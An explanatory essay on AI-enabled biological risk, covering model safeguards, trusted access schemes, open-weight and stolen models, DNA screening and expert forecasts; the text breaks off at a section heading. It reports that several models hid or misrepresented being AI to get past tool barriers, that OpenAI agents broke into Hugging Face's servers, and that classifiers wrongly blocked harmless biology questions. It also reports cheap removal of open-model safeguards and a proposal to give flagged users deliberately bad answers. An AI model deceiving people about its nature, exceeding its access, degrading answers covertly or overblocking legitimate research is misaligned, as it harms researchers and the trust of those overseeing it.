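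Checks on account holders target different people from other safeguards. Blocking users in certain countries is meant to hinder state programmes, but people can disguise their location, and the countries under sanctions aren't the same as those that pose a real threat. Identity checks make users accountable and may deter a lone attacker who fears being traced. They don't stop someone with stolen documents, and they exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

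The forum also lists a proposal to slow down suspicious users or give them useless answers without telling them. An attacker might waste weeks before noticing, but so might a vaccine researcher flagged by mistake, who would have no way of knowing that the answers were deliberately bad. If companies did this even occasionally, any scientist would have reason to doubt a model's answers. Refusing openly reveals more to an attacker but is much safer for everyone else.

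### The dispute over blocking biology

In February 2026, Anthropic's classifiers were aimed at known biological weapons. The company said that extending them to everything that might help a skilled team invent a new weapon could have "serious costs to society" by slowing useful research. It wasn't sure that any way of making the risk of new weapons very low would be justified.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with safeguards that blocked almost all of biology. Fable 5 is the public version of the model that Anthropic offers to vetted users as Mythos 5. When a classifier judges a request too close to dangerous biology, the system passes it to a weaker Opus model, a switch that Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery and scientific research, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash when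 users learned that the system would redirect questions about biological and chemical research.

Some of the blocks were plainly mistakes. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms had triggered the classifier. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the classifier was triggering at the start of new sessions in Anthropic's programming tool, even when the user had typed only "Hello". Presumably something else in the session triggered it, such as files the tool had loaded. Blocking a greeting doesn't improve biosecurity, and it leads researchers to see the safeguard as a nuisance.

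Anthropic replied in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that the model was too capable for narrow blocking. The company said its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. As examples of dual use, it noted that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked only explicit talk of weapons would miss a skilled user who described the same work as medicine.

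Anthropic also had a practical reason to start with a crude classifier. Refining it first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, so the company chose to release the model and improve the classifier later. Programmers and office workers got the model sooner, but the wrongly blocked questions mostly affected biologists. This was defensible for a short period, since a wrongly blocked question does less harm than a pandemic. But Anthropic also gained commercially from the early release, which is a reason to judge it by how quickly it fixed the classifier.

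By August, Anthropic had fixed part of the problem. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked inside and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests. This mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development, because the system redirects a large share of requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

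How much a biologist loses when an Opus model answers instead of Fable depends on the gap between the two models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 score about the same. This weakens both sides' arguments, at least for questions about established methods, because a researcher or an attacker who gets Opus 5 loses little.

The gap is probably larger for inventive work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 protein design software and asked it to design molecules that attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations made and tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical protein design. Anthropic didn't publish the same test for Opus 5, so the result doesn't measure how much blocked researchers are missing, but it suggests the loss could be serious for people designing medicines. Anthropic worries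 about skilled attackers using the same ability.

Some of Anthropic's policies are in tension. Its *Expanding support for scientists*, from late August, offers research projects up to $50,000 in free credits, but biologists and chemists can't spend them on the strongest models. OpenAI has had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and says that OpenAI has chosen to put safety first in doubtful cases. OpenAI has also been criticized for safeguards that are too weak, since ChatGPT reportedly gave accurate instructions to people asking about poisons.

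### Trusted access, and who grants it

Both companies' long-term answer is trusted access, which involves vetting users. If a conversation doesn't reveal whether someone is making a vaccine or a weapon, the company can ask where they work, what the project is for and how the laboratory handles dangerous material. The public version can then stay restricted without shutting out every professional. These checks are meant to keep the most advanced help away from trained groups and state programmes, which can make harmful work sound legitimate.

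The idea has spread quickly. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity checks for particular model capabilities as experimental or proposed. By February 2026, Anthropic had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 people at one large life sciences company, and a few hundred users elsewhere, from its classifiers. Large organisations must now show that each exempt employee needs the access. Anthropic also supplies a version of Claude without the classifiers to US officials and contractors with security clearances, on isolated government networks.

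Anthropic's newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biological safeguards but all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that point, only US organisations had access to the model, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign partners.

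OpenAI has several access routes for biology research. Organisations can use its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to apply for fewer restrictions on its ordinary models by describing themselves and their intended uses. GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biological model, has a separate application. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the company introduced that model in April 2026 and added a programme called Rosalind Biodefense in May.

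Through Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI not only lifts a restriction but also pays for model access and gives practical help to developers working on defences against outbreaks, such as early detection, disease modelling and screening of DNA orders. The developers' programme is open to qualified applicants from any country. Separately, OpenAI has opened the model to selected US government and allied teams with public health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring how AI can help to design treatments, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, also has access.

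This seems a better use of limited trust than exempting paying customers, because it favours work that would reduce the damage from an attack. But the benefits are still mostly plans. The partners quoted in OpenAI's announcement say what they are examining or hope to test, and the announcement doesn't report a finished tool or compare GPT-Rosalind with the models the partners used before.

The selection also favours established institutions. OpenAI's special access programme is for organisations that have service agreements with it, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls. This is sensible, since a laboratory with poor security shouldn't get the strongest model. But a small university group may do good science and have little paperwork, and a scientist in a poorer country may not belong to an institution that an American company recognises. If the strongest models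 speed up research as much as their developers claim, these researchers will fall further behind.

The companies make these decisions, sometimes with the US government, and they have interests of their own. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme* reports that Anthropic intends to run early-stage drug programmes, has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, and has the chief executive of Novartis on its board. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, says it is always balancing faster progress on medicines against the risk. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has favoured its partners. But it may soon be deciding whether competing drug developers can use its best model, and a rejected competitor would have an obvious reason to suspect the decision.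 Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company would help reduce that suspicion.

Vetting also becomes less reliable as a scheme grows. If each of 10,000 exempt users had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 63 percent. Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time and says it monitors exempt users and leaked credentials.

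Background checks cannot reliably predict what a qualified person will do later. Almost any trusted access scheme would have approved Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. Investigators might have noticed something suspicious in a record of his questions to a model, so a company has good reason to keep monitoring the scientists it approves.

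## Downloadable models, stolen models and defences outside the model

A company can monitor the scientists it approves because it runs the model. Every request passes through its computers, where it can block an answer or close an account. But someone with a copy of the model's weights (another name for its parameters) can run the model on their own machines and leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs. The company can't review that person's conversations or cut off their access. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can retrain it to comply.

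Weights get into other hands when a developer publishes them or a thief takes them, and nobody can undo either.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In a 2026 study, a team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", according to Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biology. In a larger test, a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, altered all 21 of the popular open-weight models it tested so that they bypassed their safeguards, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

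The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. But one person who removes them can share the altered model with people who couldn't have done it themselves. The report also warns that attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The gap on virology troubleshooting still looks small, since the best open-weight model in Reflection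 AI's comparison scored about as well on the VCT as Mythos 5.1, though the two scores come from different versions of the test.

Closed models have a clearer lead when all kinds of work are considered together. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot says its strongest model, Kimi K3, still trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. Closed models may also be further ahead in inventive biology, which troubleshooting questions don't measure. But downloadable models barely lag on established methods, so the delay can't be relied on for protection there.

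Open-weight models also refuse less often than closed ones, even before anyone alters them. *BioTIER* (2026) compares 52 language models on how well they refuse dangerous biology requests without refusing harmless ones. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal score, 47.1 percent, far below the scores of the best closed models.

A few weeks after the first test, the BioTIER researchers retested four closed models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved by 28 percentage points, and Google's service was now blocking requests itself. GPT-5.5 had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20 by 12. A company that runs its own model can strengthen or weaken its safeguards within weeks, but the developer of a downloaded model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it.

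### Testing for the worst case

A company can reasonably judge a closed model as it will actually run, with its classifiers and monitoring in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it through retraining. Write $c$ for the model's capability as released, $g$ for what retraining could add, and $T$ for the level at which the help becomes dangerous. An open-weight model reaches the threshold when

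$$c + g \geq T, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c \geq T - g$$

A developer should therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Estimating $g$ is difficult because the developer's staff have a few weeks to try to improve the model, while its users have years and will get better tools.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the model's worst-case risk by training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, including at tasks related to creating threats, and letting it browse the web. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biology. OpenAI had released o3 almost four months earlier, so on these tests the open-weight model was at least that far behind.

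This was a sensible test, and it gave OpenAI a better reason to release the model than testing the unmodified version would have. But the test relied on OpenAI's rating of o3, and on its staff being about as good at retraining the model as a determined attacker.

Few developers go this far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed testing practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against four of them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Some developers had released their models before the proposal existed, so it would be unfair to treat every failure as negligence. Still, the public usually has no worst-case estimate for a model that anyone can download.

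### The case for openness

Open-weight models have large benefits. Guerra calls them a central part of AI research, partly because they let organisations run a model without depending on another company. A hospital, for example, can use one while keeping patient records on its own computers. Outside scientists can also examine an open-weight model directly and repeat one another's tests on the same version. Scientists who study a closed model need the company's cooperation, and the company may change the model halfway through their work. Openness therefore helps with the first step in the argument about trust, because outsiders can check a developer's claims.

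The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at the effect of advanced open-weight models in particular, and it infers the models' value from research on open science and open-source software. But these models spread quickly. In July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

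In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. In a cybersecurity example reported by CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on Claude models had misclassified its defensive work as an attack.

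The argument is weaker for biology. A programmer with a good model may be able to fix a security flaw within days, but a vaccine has to pass clinical trials and then reach millions of people. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, the attackers may benefit first.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones. They also agree about most models. The hard cases are models like Beam and its rivals, which outscore virologists on troubleshooting and are already available to everyone.

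### Protections built into the weights

Users can remove any safeguard that runs alongside an open-weight model, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and further training often restores knowledge that unlearning has removed.

Data filtering removes dangerous documents before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. In 2025, researchers tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data they had filtered in several stages. They then tried to undo the protection by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

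This is the most encouraging result so far for open-weight models, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with a question, for instance through a search tool. Attackers would therefore have to find the information themselves. That could seriously hinder a novice who doesn't know what to look for, but a trained group would probably manage it.

The models in the study were also small by current standards, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. A developer would want to know how filtering affects related abilities, since a model that knows little about dangerous viruses is less useful for making vaccines against them. Filtering future models does nothing about the capable, unfiltered ones that people have already downloaded.

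Guerra thinks tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal but doubts whether anyone will ever achieve them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more hopeful about the research. It argues that researchers have studied how to protect open-weight models much less than closed ones, even though open-weight models can be attacked in more ways. If so, there may be easy improvements that nobody has found yet.

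### Keeping closed models from thieves

Someone who steals a model can use it as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight one. Thieves have no reason to steal what they can download, so they will want the strongest closed models. They might obtain a version that never had safeguards, because developers keep such versions for testing. The developer may not discover the theft for months and has no way to get the copy back.

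Developers can reduce the risk of theft by letting very few employees reach the weights, requiring two people to approve any access, and limiting how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. In a made-up example, a model's weights take up one terabyte and the system lets out at most one gigabyte an hour. Copying the whole model would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't help if they aren't looking, or if an employee carries the weights out on a disk.

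Some developers use the same thresholds for security as for their other safeguards. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered theft as well as misuse. They were meant to stop criminal and terrorist groups, but Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a state that specifically targeted it. OpenAI's framework also called for stronger security once a model reached the "High" level.

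These companies therefore promised the least protection against the attackers most likely to succeed. The biological weapons risk is smaller than this suggests, because a state programme already has scientists and gains less from a model than a novice would. But a state could lose control of its copy or give it to others. If the copy became public, it would be an open-weight model that nobody had tested for release.

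### Biological design tools and the agents that run them

Many biological design tools are already free to download. Until recently, they were hard to use without training. A user had to choose the right tool, put the data into the right form, write small programs, interpret the output and feed it into the next tool.

An AI agent can help with each of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) distinguishes two dangers. Agents may enable people to use biological tools they couldn't have used before, and they may help experts design something more harmful than they could have designed alone. The forum points out that an agent can create the first danger just by operating existing tools, without advancing biology.

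The evidence that agents lower the barrier is stronger. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. The study covered only these first interactions, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing directly whether agents can then use the tools to design something that works.

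Developers of design tools have also tried leaving dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, this slows attackers but does not stop them. Researchers partly restored the missing ability by retraining the model. Such retraining used to require experience in computational biology, but coding assistants are reducing the skill needed.

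Filtering seems to have held up less well here than in the language models. One possible reason is that viruses share biological patterns with the organisms whose genomes remain in the training data, so the model may still learn part of the ability that filtering was meant to prevent.

Another idea is to build barriers into the tools so that AI agents can't operate them for non-experts. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found such barriers ineffective against current agents, largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented the fact that they were AI systems. It would be unwise to rely on agents identifying themselves honestly. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that protection has to cover the model, the tool and the systems that connect them. Monitoring also has to follow what an agent does across many steps, since each request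 may look harmless on its own.

Restricting new data may work better than restricting tools. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Guerra is more worried about open data from universities and research institutes than about drug companies' data, which is mostly private already. Guerra proposes tiered access, in which vetted scientists could use the data most relevant to misuse. Researchers already have to apply for access to human genome data that could compromise people's privacy.

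Open data has helped biology move quickly, and an application process would slow some projects. The scheme also can't recover what scientists have already published. It makes most sense for new experiments that measure what makes a pathogen more dangerous, where the data is sensitive, fairly small in quantity and not yet public.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. The strategy assumes that a capable attacker can get past any one of them. The host of a RAND (2026) podcast said the strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. The measures form four lines of defence, and an attacker who has a model without safeguards weakens some much more than others.

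| Line of defence | Measures in RAND's strategy | Effect on someone using an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Little for models already downloaded, though access to new data and tools can still be limited |
| Control of materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Unchanged |
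| Detection of misuse | Two: monitoring the use of AI models, and sharing warning signs | No view of what the person asks the model, but other signs remain |
| Response and attribution | Three: early warning of outbreaks, finding out who is responsible, and rapid response | Unchanged |

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) had already listed many of the same measures. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because one person who helped write the list also worked on RAND's strategy.

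Screening DNA orders is the main control on materials, and it applies when a plan on a computer has to become something physical. Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones, checks who the customer is, and asks for an explanation if something matches. These checks don't depend on whether the customer got the design from a textbook, a closed model or a stolen one, so they still work when a model's own safeguards are gone.

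The databases are a weakness because a fixed list can't contain a sequence that nobody has seen before. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that such lists won't be sufficient once people can easily design new organisms, but judged that ability to be well beyond the AI systems of the time. Disguising a known sequence is easier, and the agents in Reflection AI's tests already had some success at it. The Frontier Model Forum cites more encouraging tests in which upgraded screening software caught some sequences that AI had rewritten and some that had been split into pieces. The software will need regular updates as design methods improve.

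Gaps in coverage may matter more than errors in the screening software. Suppose that companies with 90 percent of the market screen perfectly and the rest don't screen at all. Screening would stop nine out of ten attackers who chose a supplier at random, but none who knew which suppliers didn't screen. This is the main argument for requiring screening by law, and also a reason for countries to cooperate. RAND found that several of its measures become less effective if the United States acts alone.

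Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with an AI company, so a DNA order may be the first sign that anyone else can see. A single rejected order usually means little, but it means more if the same person has tried three other suppliers, or if an AI company recently banned them for asking about the same organism. Today, a different organisation is likely to hold each of those facts. RAND therefore wants companies and governments to share warning signs through a common system, which no single company, agency or country could build alone. Most people recorded in it would be innocent, for the same reason that most classifier alarms are false, so it would need strict rules about who can see the records.

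**Response.** If an attack does happen, the speed of the response largely determines how many people it harms. In the early stages of an outbreak, the number of cases grows roughly as

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of cases at the start, $t$ is the time since then and $d$ is the time the number takes to double. If cases double every four days, a warning that comes two weeks earlier arrives when there are about one-eleventh as many. Health workers might be able to trace 100 infected people and their contacts, but would struggle with 1,100.

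The systems in place in 2020 did not provide that kind of warning. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard University, examines why biological monitoring failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for the United States to invest in disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments that use AI, and in better methods for tracing an attack to its source.

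Attribution is aimed mainly at states and well-funded groups, which have a lot to lose if they are identified. But it can take years. The US government did not publicly blame Bruce Ivins for the 2001 anthrax letters until August 2008, days after his death, and did not formally close the case until 2010. A state that expected a similar delay might not be deterred, and a cult that welcomes catastrophe might not care who gets the blame. Faster outbreak detection and better treatments would limit the damage from an attack by either, and from natural epidemics, so they would be worth paying for even if the danger from AI turned out to be small. RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build.

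## Expert estimates of the overall risk

Governments choosing among these defences would like to know how likely an attack is, but researchers cannot measure this by experiment. They can count how many beginners finish a laboratory task, but not how many people who want to start an epidemic would try, or how many would succeed.

History offers too few cases to estimate the risk precisely. As far as anyone knows, no deliberate release in the past 50 years has caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. If the yearly chance had been 6 percent, the chance of going 50 years without such an epidemic would have been only about 1 in 20, so the true figure was probably lower. But the record is easily consistent with a yearly chance of 1 percent, 0.1 percent or almost zero.

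The usual substitute for measuring the overall risk is structured expert judgement, an organised summary of opinion. Researchers define an event precisely, ask many people for its probability, and combine the answers, usually by taking the median so that one wild guess can't dominate. They may also ask how the probability would change if, say, a model passed a certain test.

### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the most detailed survey of this kind. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

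The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, biosecurity think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than the average biologist. However, the superforecasters, whom the institute had invited for their forecasting record rather than their interest in biology, gave similar answers.

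The institute asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under various safeguards. To convert a yearly probability $p$ into the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, subtract the chance of ten clear years from 1:

$$P_{10} = 1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

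| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for one year | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The ten-year figures assume that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last. The experts did not claim either. They gave estimates only for 2028, and both models and defences will change.

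In the middle rows of the table, the experts rated a world in which half of all untrained people can make influenza as slightly safer than one in which a model does well on a written test, even though the former should be far more dangerous. With only 46 experts, the quarter-point gap may be noise, but the ordering suggests that they were expressing a general level of alarm more than working out the consequences of each assumption.

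The 1.5 percent figure may not be a good estimate of today's risk, even though models have already met its condition. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists in April 2025, months after the survey. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, so respondents may have pictured a world in which AI had advanced in every other way too.

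A later survey supports this reading. After o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the risk for 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3 percent. The institute defined the event slightly more broadly this time, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. It also specified that "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so the estimate for deliberate attacks alone should be lower.

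The experts estimated that safeguards would lower the risk to 0.4 percent, removing almost nine-tenths of the added risk. The institute's headline summary mentions protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders, but the full package also required frontier models to be closed. Models that outscore virologists are already free to download, so governments can no longer adopt the whole package on which the 0.4 percent estimate depends. The survey is still good evidence that experts expect layered defences to help.

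### How the answer depends on the assumptions

A survey median hides the reasoning behind it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the reasoning for one narrower danger, in which an individual or a group of up to five, with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti divides possible attackers into three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. The yearly probability is roughly

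$$P \approx E \sum_i A_i \, L_i \, O_i \, R_i$$

For each group $i$, $A$ is the number of people, $L$ is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who would get past the practical obstacles without being stopped. $R$ is the share of those remaining who would try in a given year, and $E$ is the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic.

Righetti's main scenario has two parts. AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1 percent to 11 percent, and it also helps with planning. The table multiplies out Righetti's central values, changing a few at a time. (His own simulations give 0.15 percent for the first row and 1.05 percent for the fourth.)

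| Assumptions | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Righetti's baseline | 0.16% |
| AI improves laboratory success for science graduates only | 0.47% |
| AI improves laboratory success in all three groups | 0.69% |
| AI also makes more people willing to try (Righetti's full scenario) | 1.14% |
| Full scenario, but attempts are ten times rarer | 0.11% |
| Full scenario, but each attempt is half as likely to cause an epidemic | 0.57% |

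A tenfold improvement in the science graduates' skill only triples the risk, because about three-quarters of the baseline risk comes from biologists with doctorates, the smallest group. In the full scenario, science graduates account for about 60 percent of the risk. Safeguards aimed at novices therefore address the risk that AI might create more than the risk that already exists.

People's willingness to attempt an attack is the hardest value to estimate, and the estimated risk is directly proportional to it. Righetti's baseline implies that people able to make a virus would attempt an attack about once in 120 years. Testing models cannot show whether the right figure is once in 12 years or once in 1,200.

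Righetti's 90 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent for the baseline and from 0.15 to 13 percent for the full scenario, so the two overlap. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and arrived at medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. For some values, individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

The similarity between Righetti's results and the institute's is weaker support than it appears. His reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own estimates, and this may have anchored them. The institute also recommended his superforecasters based on their answers in its own survey.

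### Whether anyone can forecast this well

A forecaster is well calibrated if events that they rate at 1 percent happen about one time in 100. Weather forecasters make so many forecasts that they can check their calibration within a year or two. Nobody can do this for forecasts of engineered epidemics. If the true yearly risk is either 0.3 or 1.5 percent, ten years without an epidemic shift the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only 1.13. Shifting them by a factor of ten would take about 190 years without one. A single epidemic would shift the odds fivefold towards the higher figure, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

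Past attempts to estimate the risk are not encouraging. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. No biological attack with mass casualties followed, but a crude chemical device might have counted under so broad a category, so it is hard to say whether the experts were wrong.

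Researchers can instead check forecasters on related questions that have since been answered. Experts have erred in both directions on these. They expected models to match virologists on a written test about five years later than the models did, and they expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did in Active Site's trial. Correcting for only one of these errors will overstate or understate the risk.

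Expertise in virology did not make forecasts of the trial's results more accurate. The median virologist predicted that 40 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster predicted 16 percent, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The forecasters who did best on questions about the trial gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18 percent, not very different from everyone else's 0.3 percent.

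The disagreement within the whole group was far larger. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. The median doesn't show this spread. If five people answered 0.005, 0.01, 0.3, 1 and 5 percent, their median would be 0.3 percent, but their average would be about 1.3 percent. A government preparing for the worst might reasonably care more about the average.

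Secrecy makes the disagreement harder to resolve. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Its organisers asked for forecasts of catastrophic pathogen risk without written reasons, because the reasons might have been dangerous. That was prudent, but it means readers can't examine the reasoning behind the forecasts.

### Opinions without probabilities

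Other reviews of expert opinion do not give a numerical estimate of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the effect of AI as very uncertain. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but a government cannot work out from it how much to spend.

Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Biosciences*, interviewed 130 people: 43 from industry, 41 from universities, 29 from government and 17 from policy organisations. About 76 percent considered AI misuse in biology an urgent concern, and 74 percent wanted clearer governance standards. Concern was highest among the policy specialists, at 94 percent, and the reported figures imply it was about two-thirds in industry and government.

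These percentages describe the interviewees' views and may not represent anyone else's. The paper's account of the interviews names some of their institutions but does not explain how the researchers chose the interviewees or how many people declined. Some worked for companies that make or screen synthetic DNA, which new rules would directly affect. Calling the risk urgent also doesn't mean calling it likely, since a person who puts it at one in 10,000 may call it urgent because so many people could die.

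One of the paper's findings cannot be right as stated. The paper reports that 91.8 percent of the interviewees who stressed misuse also found current DNA screening inadequate, which would be about 90 people. But only 47 percent of all 130 interviewees, or about 61, doubted the screening.

The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers AI risks in general, so its figures are not specific to biology. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. For smaller disasters, forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate weaponisation of AI lower.

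### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept that models outscore virologists and still think the risk is small. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and hardly any of them could. Even Righetti, who takes the danger seriously, places the present risk well below other public health priorities.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that getting information is only an early step among many toward a biological attack. An attacker also needs specialist training, equipment and materials. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

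Much of the information was already public. Peppin and colleagues quote a US national commission that concluded in January 2024 that language models added nothing significant to what was on the internet. They also found the evidence for alarm weak. An early, much-cited study, in which students used chatbots to plan an attack, had no comparison group that used only the internet. When RAND and OpenAI included such a group in their own studies, the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Three of the four studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed involved the same contractor.

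Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on past weapons programmes shows that even expert scientists took years to learn the work. The programmes were also expensive. Righetti cites estimates from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work of about $30 million for South Africa's, $80 million for Iraq's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. A lone attacker with a chatbot lacks the salary, laboratory and government protection that those programmes' scientists had.

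The claim in this case that models add nothing to an internet search was based on GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and later trials of written plans and computer tasks contradict it. The claim that information is not enough has held up well, since the best laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit from AI. The comparison with state programmes is somewhat unfair to the other side, because those governments wanted reliable arsenals, while someone who wants an epidemic needs only one release to spread.

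### The reply, and a middle view

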